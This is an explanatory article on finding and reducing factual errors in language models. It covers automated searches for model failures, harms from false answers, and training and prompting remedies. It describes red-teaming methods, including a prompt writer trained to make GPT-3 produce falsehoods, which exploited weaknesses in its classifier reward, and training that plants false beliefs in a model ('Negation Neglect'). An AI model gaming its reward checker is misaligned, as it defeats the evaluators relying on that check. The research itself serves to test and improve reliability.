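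## Automated searches for failures and the harm false answers can do

A tester who chooses the facts, as in the Curie example, can miss subjects where a model is weak. In an automated search, a program generates questions, puts them to the model, checks the answers, and then asks more about subjects close to those the model got wrong.

### Searching Wikipedia for errors

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched the English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs on 7.1 million pages. They call their method stochastic error ascent (SEA). Each round works like this:

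1. The program selects 40 paragraphs. In the first round, it draws them at random from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them, for a total of 25 per paragraph.
3. The tested model answers without seeing the paragraph, and the program compares its answers with GPT-4o's answer key.
4. If the model gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
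5. The program looks for paragraphs similar to the source errors and randomly picks 40 of them for the next round.

The program turns each paragraph into a vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, as Lu and colleagues did for subjects and answers. To save time, it compares page summaries first, then paragraphs on the most similar pages. It also records which source errors led the search to which others, and it stops searching around a source error if the paragraphs found from it have an average error rate below 50%.

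Twenty rounds produced 20,000 questions for each of eight models and cost about $29 to $77 per model in total. Writing the questions cost around $30 for each model. Answering them cost $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning even for multiple-choice questions.

Song and colleagues compared SEA with two other automated methods. On equal numbers of questions, the models got an average of 38% wrong with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests on given topics. Each error cost about 0.6 cents to find with SEA and 5.4 cents with AutoBencher. The other method, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks without a knowledge base. It found between 3 and 13 failed tasks per model, while SEA found between 203 and 355 source errors, which are paragraphs with many wrong answers. Song and colleagues report that SEA found about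 40 times as many errors, but the ratio means little because failed tasks and source errors are different units.

A comparison on four models gives the best evidence that the search itself works. The error rate climbed when the program looked for paragraphs similar to earlier errors, but barely rose when it chose paragraphs at random in every round. Errors therefore tend to cluster by subject, at least in these models from 2024 and early 2025.

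Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found that the paragraph supported the answer every time. This suggests that GPT-4o wrote the questions faithfully, but it doesn't show that the paragraphs were correct or up to date. If a model rightly contradicts an outdated paragraph, the program counts the correct answer as an error and looks for similar paragraphs.

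### When the search rewards nonsense

In an earlier search, described in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements, with no source text to check its answers against. They collected statements with prompts such as "A weird fact:" and paid people to label 20,000 of them, with two labels per statement. The researchers counted 60% as true by common knowledge, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The two labelers agreed on only 60.5% of the statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%.

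The resulting dataset, CommonClaim, records what people commonly believe, which is not always true. For example, labelers marked the false claim that camels store water in their humps as true.

Casper and colleagues used the labels to train a set of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They then trained the small model GPT-2-large to write prompts, rewarding it when the classifiers judged GPT-3's continuation to be false. They also rewarded it for varying its prompts. Without that reward, it wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

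The classifiers judged 30% of the original statements false, compared with 74% of the continuations that the trained prompt writer obtained. Most of its prompts were about American politics. The 74% is not a reliable count of false claims, because the classifiers recognized only 44% of the statements that people had labeled false in a validation test, and their training data contained very little about politics. Casper and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to recognize political falsehoods. However, some of the continuations in their paper are garbled, including one about "President Donald Trudeau", so the prompt writer may partly have found text that the classifiers misjudged.

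This problem was worse for classifiers trained instead on the existing *CREAK* claims. They labeled 95% of the continuations false, but the text tended to be offensive or violent and made no claim that could be true or false. Classifiers trained on labels from ChatGPT were similarly easy to exploit.

The accuracy of the checker therefore limits how well a search can work. Suppose that 2% of a model's 10,000 answers are false, and that a checker catches 90% of the false answers but also flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 180 false answers and 490 true ones, so only 27% of the flagged answers are false. A program that looks for more answers like the flagged ones will mostly be following up the checker's mistakes.

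Neither of these searches used one-word edits, but contrast pairs could make verification easier. A tester with reliable marriage and divorce dates for thousands of couples knows the correct answers to both questions before the search begins. A program can flag every couple for whom the model gives the wedding year twice, then test other couples from the same country or period. For couples who never divorced, someone still has to judge whether the reply treats the divorce as real, but this is simpler than deciding whether an arbitrary statement is true. However, such a search finds only the kind of error that the pairs test.

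### Failure rates in a search and in ordinary use

A search is designed to include more of the kinds of questions a model gets wrong. The model's error rate in the search can therefore be far higher than the rate users encounter, as this invented example shows.

| Kind of question | Error rate | Share of ordinary questions | Share of searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 1% | 95% | 0% |
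| Less familiar facts | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Facts that the model often confuses | 50% | 1% | 80% |

The overall rate is the sum of each error rate multiplied by its share of the questions:

overall error rate = Σ (share of questions × error rate)

This gives 1.85% for ordinary questions and 42% for the searched ones, although the model is the same.

A question set built by searching for one model's errors can also be unfair to that model. In tests by Song and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 68.9% of the questions from GPT-4o's search but only 49.0% of those from its own. The questions from DeepSeek-V3's search were harder in general, since all seven models compared did worse on them than on GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell the least, from 60.3% to 56.2%, probably because the questions from its own search were tailored to its weaknesses. Testers who want to compare two models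 should use questions that did not come from a search against either one.

To estimate how often a model makes errors in ordinary use, a tester needs a random sample of questions that people really ask. Random Wikipedia paragraphs are closer to this than a set found by searching for failures, but most people don't choose their questions that way. The sample also has to be large if errors are rare. If a model answers 300 randomly sampled questions without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would do the same about 5% of the time.

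A low rate of false answers can still affect many people. If users asked a model 10 million questions a day and it answered one in 10,000 falsely, it would give 1,000 false answers daily. The harm depends on what those answers are about and whether anyone acts on them.

### Consent to marriage and consent to divorce

Changing one word in a statement about family law could mislead someone making an important decision:

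- In England and Wales, a marriage needs both parties' consent.
- In England and Wales, a divorce needs both parties' consent.

The statement about divorce is false. The UK government's guide *Get a divorce* explains that one spouse can apply alone, while a joint application requires both to agree. According to another government guide, *Reply to a divorce application*, the other spouse can disagree only for a legal reason, such as the court having no power over the case, and not simply because they don't want a divorce.

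Older texts could make the false statement look plausible. Before the Divorce, Dissolution and Separation Act 2020 took effect, an applicant had to establish one of five facts, such as two years' separation with the other spouse's consent to the divorce. According to the website Child Law Advice, the court must now accept the applicant's statement that the marriage has irretrievably broken down as conclusive evidence. A tester who took the answer from an old textbook might therefore use an outdated answer key.

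The statement about marriage is true as a general rule but needs careful wording. Under section 12 of the *Matrimonial Causes Act 1973*, a marriage is "voidable" if one party did not validly consent, for example because of duress. This means that the marriage exists, but a court can annul it. *Voidable marriages* (Mostyn, 2024) discusses a 2023 case in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that such a marriage is not void from the start. A tester should therefore accept a reply that explains this distinction, even if the reply isn't simply "true".

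The false version, that a divorce requires both spouses' consent, could do the most harm to someone whose spouse refuses. A person in an abusive marriage might stay because they believe they cannot legally leave, or give up money for consent they don't need. The refusing spouse could also be harmed if they ignored the court's deadline for a reply because they thought their refusal would stop the divorce. These are possible consequences of believing the statement, not results from a model test.

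### Small errors in medical questions

Medical questions can contain false details that a user has misread or misremembered. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026), in *AdversaRiskQA*, tested whether models correct such details. They wrote 400 prompts about health, finance and law, each with a confident falsehood followed by a question. One prompt reads, "As we know, the human body has 106 bones", followed by a question about which bone is the longest. The adult body normally has 206. A reply that correctly names the femur still counts as a failure if it leaves the number uncorrected.

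Half of the prompts were about health, with 100 basic and 100 advanced questions. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply would make a reader realize that the premise was false. The table shows the share of replies that did so.

| Model | Basic health questions | Advanced health questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77% | 65% |
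| Qwen3-30B | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 48% |

Some of these failures were invalid replies rather than accepted falsehoods. Qwen3-Next-80B gave an empty or otherwise invalid reply to 50 of the 200 health prompts, and Szelestey and colleagues counted these as incorrect. The model's scores rose to 96% and 91% after they removed every prompt to which any model had given an invalid reply. But that left only 95 health prompts, and the removed ones may have been more sensitive or difficult.

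GPT-5 gave no invalid replies, so all 23 of its failures, about one reply in nine, were replies in which the judge found no adequate correction. The judge agreed with people on 90% to 95% of sampled replies across all three subjects, so some of these failures may be scoring errors.

Parts of the answer key are open to dispute. All six models failed on a prompt that says glucosamine, a supplement people take for their joints, has no effect on lifespan. The key treats this as false, but the evidence that glucosamine helps people live longer comes mainly from observational studies, which cannot easily separate its effect from those of supplement users' other habits. A model that does not challenge this premise has not clearly made a mistake.

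Other falsehoods could directly affect a patient's choices. One prompt combines a question about treating low-risk prostate cancer with the false claim that active surveillance inevitably causes impotence and incontinence. Active surveillance means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses. A patient who believed the claim might choose surgery or radiotherapy to avoid these side effects, which both treatments can cause. All six models corrected the claim.

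Szelestey and colleagues also counted correct facts in Qwen3-30B's longer answers. On health questions, the model gave an average of 8.5 correct facts when the prompt contained a falsehood and 9.3 when it didn't. They found no significant overall effect of false premises on accuracy, so a model can leave one falsehood uncorrected and still give mostly accurate information.

These figures don't measure how often models give dangerous medical advice. Every prompt in the main test stated a falsehood with unusual confidence, and many asked about something else. The test also has no paraphrase baseline like the one used for MedPerturb and no matched true premises, which replacing "106" with "206" would provide.

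### A false murder story

A false answer about a named person can cause harm even when the question contains no falsehood. In March 2025, the Austrian data protection organization noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure. He had asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the complaint, nobody had ever accused him of a crime.

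The reply combined this story with correct details, including the number of his sons and his hometown, Trondheim. Such details make the person easier to identify and may make the false parts more believable. Holmen said in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that he was most scared that someone could read the reply and believe it. The complaint describes his distress and the possible damage if the story spread in his community, but it doesn't report that anyone believed it.

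noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and noyb reports that it no longer repeated the story. In a separate investigation, Canadian privacy regulators concluded in findings released in May 2026 that OpenAI had failed to meet several legal requirements, including accuracy, as Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings* reports. That investigation covered ChatGPT when it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

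Holmen asked one ordinary question rather than running a contrast test. His case shows that a serious false accusation can occur in normal use, but it doesn't give a failure rate or show that the model confused two facts about him.

A contrast test could look for a related error by asking what year someone was "acquitted" and what year they were "convicted". A model that gave the year of the acquittal for both would falsely imply that the person had been found guilty. Testers could use invented court records to avoid generating new accusations against real people, but the test would then measure reading rather than factual recall.

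## Remedies and their side effects

Developers can try to prevent these errors by training the model differently or by adding a step before it answers, such as checking the question. Either approach can also make the model reject true claims.

### Training on contrast pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. In one review, an editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of edited reviews. When trained only on the edited reviews, it classified 62.5% of originals and 89.1% of edited reviews correctly. Training on both sets raised these figures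 to 81.7% and 92.0%, though some of the gain may be due to the combined set containing more reviews.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later found that models trained on edited pairs to decide whether one sentence follows from another generalized no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. The models trained on edited pairs could also do worse on difficult examples. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers a possible reason. Editors may reuse a few simple patterns, so the pairs cover only some of the features that matter. For example, if every training pair swapped "marry" and "divorce", a model might learn nothing about "acquitted" and "convicted".

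In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) found more varied edits in Wikipedia's revision history. Annotators examined about 305,000 revised sentences and judged that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. For each of these, writers produced two claims where possible, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new. For instance, an update to Toyota's sales figures changed the claim that the Prius had sold more than 5 million units from false to true. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, also includes revisions that annotators invented.

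A model trained on FEVER, an older collection of claims and evidence, changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, while accuracy on FEVER fell from 95.1% to 94.2%. Training on VitaminC alone reduced FEVER accuracy to 74.6%, so the older examples were still needed.

### Edits that were missing from training

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested how far such gains extend. They trained Qwen3 models to judge from a passage of evidence whether a claim was true. They altered the numbers in the claims in six ways, then repeated the training with one kind of edit left out each time. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model rejected claims that an edit had made false.

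| Edit | Example | No extra training | Trained on all six edits | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" with a wrong number | "50 years" to "about 5 years" | 85.1% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Wrong number in words | "3.5%" to "thirty-five percent" | 69.6% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Wrong range | "30 million" to "10–15 million" | 82.4% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Minus sign | "5%" to "-5%" | 27.3% | 98.1% | 67.3% |
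| Hidden number | "3.5%" to "####" | 8.9% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Random number | "12 points" to "47 points" | 87.0% | 99.5% | 94.0% |

The gains extend only partly to edits the model has not seen, although Aarnes and Setty conclude that they do extend. When training left out hidden numbers or numbers in words, the model did badly on those edits. It did well on unseen ranges and uses of "about", but largely because it rejected true claims too. When training left out "about", the model accepted only 54.0% of the true claims containing it, compared with 89.2% after training on all six edits. For ranges, the figure fell from 93.2% to 65.8%.

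Training only on unaltered claims did the most damage. The resulting model rejected 8.7% of the claims that edits had made false, compared with 62.8% for the model with no extra training. The trained model had apparently learned to confirm familiar-looking claims without comparing the numbers with the evidence.

The model trained on all six edits rejected 97.7% of the false claims, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Much of this gap comes from claims with hidden numbers, which Aarnes and Setty count as false, although a reader might reasonably say they can't be judged. Without these claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would score roughly 87%.

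The training also failed to carry over when the evidence changed instead of the claim. On pairs from VitaminC that differed only by a number in the evidence, pair accuracy fell from 84.3% before training to 54.5% after. The trained model accepted, for example, that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" on evidence that it had made $24.9 million. It seemed to check whether the two numbers were close and to ignore "more than". Training on both kinds of pair raised pair accuracy to 97.2% without reducing accuracy on the altered claims.

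Aarnes and Setty used one model family, ran each experiment once and always supplied the correct evidence. Their results therefore don't show whether training on relation words would improve factual recall. They suggest that a developer should keep some kinds of edit out of training, then test on those edits and on true claims.

### Training on false statements labeled as false

A developer might also try to teach a model that a claim is false by training it on documents that contain the claim and a warning. In 2026, researchers reported that this can have the opposite effect, which they called Negation Neglect. They made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents describing each as true. They added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was fabricated and that nobody should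 believe it.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

| Training documents | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The false story without a warning | 92.4% |
| The false story with warnings before and after it | 88.6% |
| The false story with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
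| Sentences that deny the claim directly | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much. But when the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model treated the claim as true in only 15.3% of its answers. So the model could understand the warnings in context, but training on the same documents still led it to treat the claim as true.

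The wording that worked best put the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Even this wording did not fully work in one case. After training on documents that said an invented man was not a dentist, the model denied that he was one when asked open questions, but still wrote "dentist" 7% of the time when asked to fill in his job. Stopping the model from learning to predict words about dentistry reduced this to 1.6%.

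In another experiment, researchers trained a smaller model on documents with repeated warnings about a claim, along with answers that denied it. The model learned to treat the claim as false. When they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began asserting the claim again. The researchers think this happens because training favors solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't know why it does.

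In the Curie example, this suggests avoiding a document that describes their divorce in detail under the heading "The following is false". A sentence such as "Marie and Pierre Curie never divorced, and were still married when he died in 1906" is safer because it contains both the denial and the true fact. The result is less worrying for training like that of Aarnes and Setty, where the model learns to predict a verdict on a claim rather than to write the claim. It is also uncertain how far the effect applies to a model's original training, where documents about one false claim are mixed with many others that contradict it.

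### Checking the premise before answering

Another remedy adds a step before the answer and leaves the model's training unchanged. A program has the model list the question's assumptions, check each one, and correct any it judges false. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested this and several alternatives on questions with false premises and on ordinary ones.

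They scored replies from 1 to 5. A clear, well-explained correction of a false premise earned 5, and so did answering a sound question without challenging it. To estimate how common false premises are, they labeled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% had one. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without added documents. The last column is calculated from their scores, assuming that 13% of questions have a false premise.

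| Method | False premises scoring 5 | Sound questions scoring 5 | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| List and check each assumption | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| First ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

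Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best for a realistic mix of questions. But the prompt tuned on both sound and false-premise questions did about as well on that mix and corrected far more false premises. Including sound questions in the tuning therefore makes the trade-off less severe. The scores for sound questions measure only whether the model challenged the premise, so a wrong answer could still earn a 5.

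The checking was the weak point. When the researchers gave Gemini individual assumptions from the cancer questions, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from database entries, it rejected 92.3% of the false assumptions and accepted 74.0% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found that the checkers often rejected assumptions they couldn't verify.

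A checker can do net harm even if it makes far fewer mistakes than this. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and that a model without a checker corrects 40% of the false premises and never challenges a sound question. With a checker, it corrects 90% of them but also challenges 10% of the sound questions.

| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| False premises corrected, out of 130 | 52 | 117 |
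| Sound questions answered normally, out of 870 | 870 | 783 |
| Total handled well | 922 | 900 |

The checker corrects 65 more false premises but spoils 87 replies that would have been fine. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, it helps only when:

false-alarm rate < p × (c − b) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of questions with a false premise, b is the share of false premises that the model corrects without the checker, and c is the share it corrects with the checker. In this example, the limit is about 7.5%. A question with several assumptions gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 4% of true assumptions, independently of one another, it will challenge about 12% of sound questions that contain three assumptions.

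The balance also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If leaving a false premise uncorrected were twice as bad as challenging a sound question, the checker in the example would be worth using. That might be true of some medical questions, where false premises may also be more common than 13%.

### Reasoning for longer

Extended reasoning helped models recall facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, but it is less effective against false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. They gave the same queries to each model with reasoning off and on, or at a low and a higher setting. They counted a response as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one.

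| Model | False claims, less reasoning | False claims, more reasoning | True claims, less reasoning | True claims, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

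Every model did better on false claims with more reasoning but still failed to reject 26% to 42% of them. For Qwen 3 8B, lower accuracy on true claims offset much of the gain. When the user demanded an article with evidence, the failure rate on false claims was between 37% and 70%, even with reasoning.

Models also gave fewer neutral answers when they reasoned, which is a disadvantage when the evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on such claims fell from 25.7% to 7.9%. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of these responses, but most of that group then introduced a small factual error and built a confident argument on it.

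These models date from 2025, but reasoning caused a similar problem for the newer Gemini 3 Flash when it checked assumptions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, turning reasoning on reduced the share of true assumptions that the model accepted from 32.8% to 21.6% for the cancer questions, and from 67.7% to 53.0% for the database questions with four retrieved passages.

### Searching the web

Wang and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. Search raised its acceptance of true assumptions in the database questions from 74.0% to 76.3%, a difference of seven items out of 300, and slightly lowered it in the cancer questions. When Gemini answered the cancer questions directly, 29% of its replies to false premises scored 5, with or without search.

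A search can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to detect that the question needs checking and select reliable sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with specious numbers influenced four models about as much as sources with plausible methods. Turning reasoning on did not correct this. After a search, a model could therefore still give a wrong answer, this time taken from a bad source.

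Comparisons of the same one-word contrast pairs with and without search are hard to find. A useful experiment would run a larger version of the earlier marriage and divorce probe set with reasoning and search each turned on and off. A developer could also train a model on pairs such as "born" and "died" and check whether it then answers the marriage and divorce questions more accurately.
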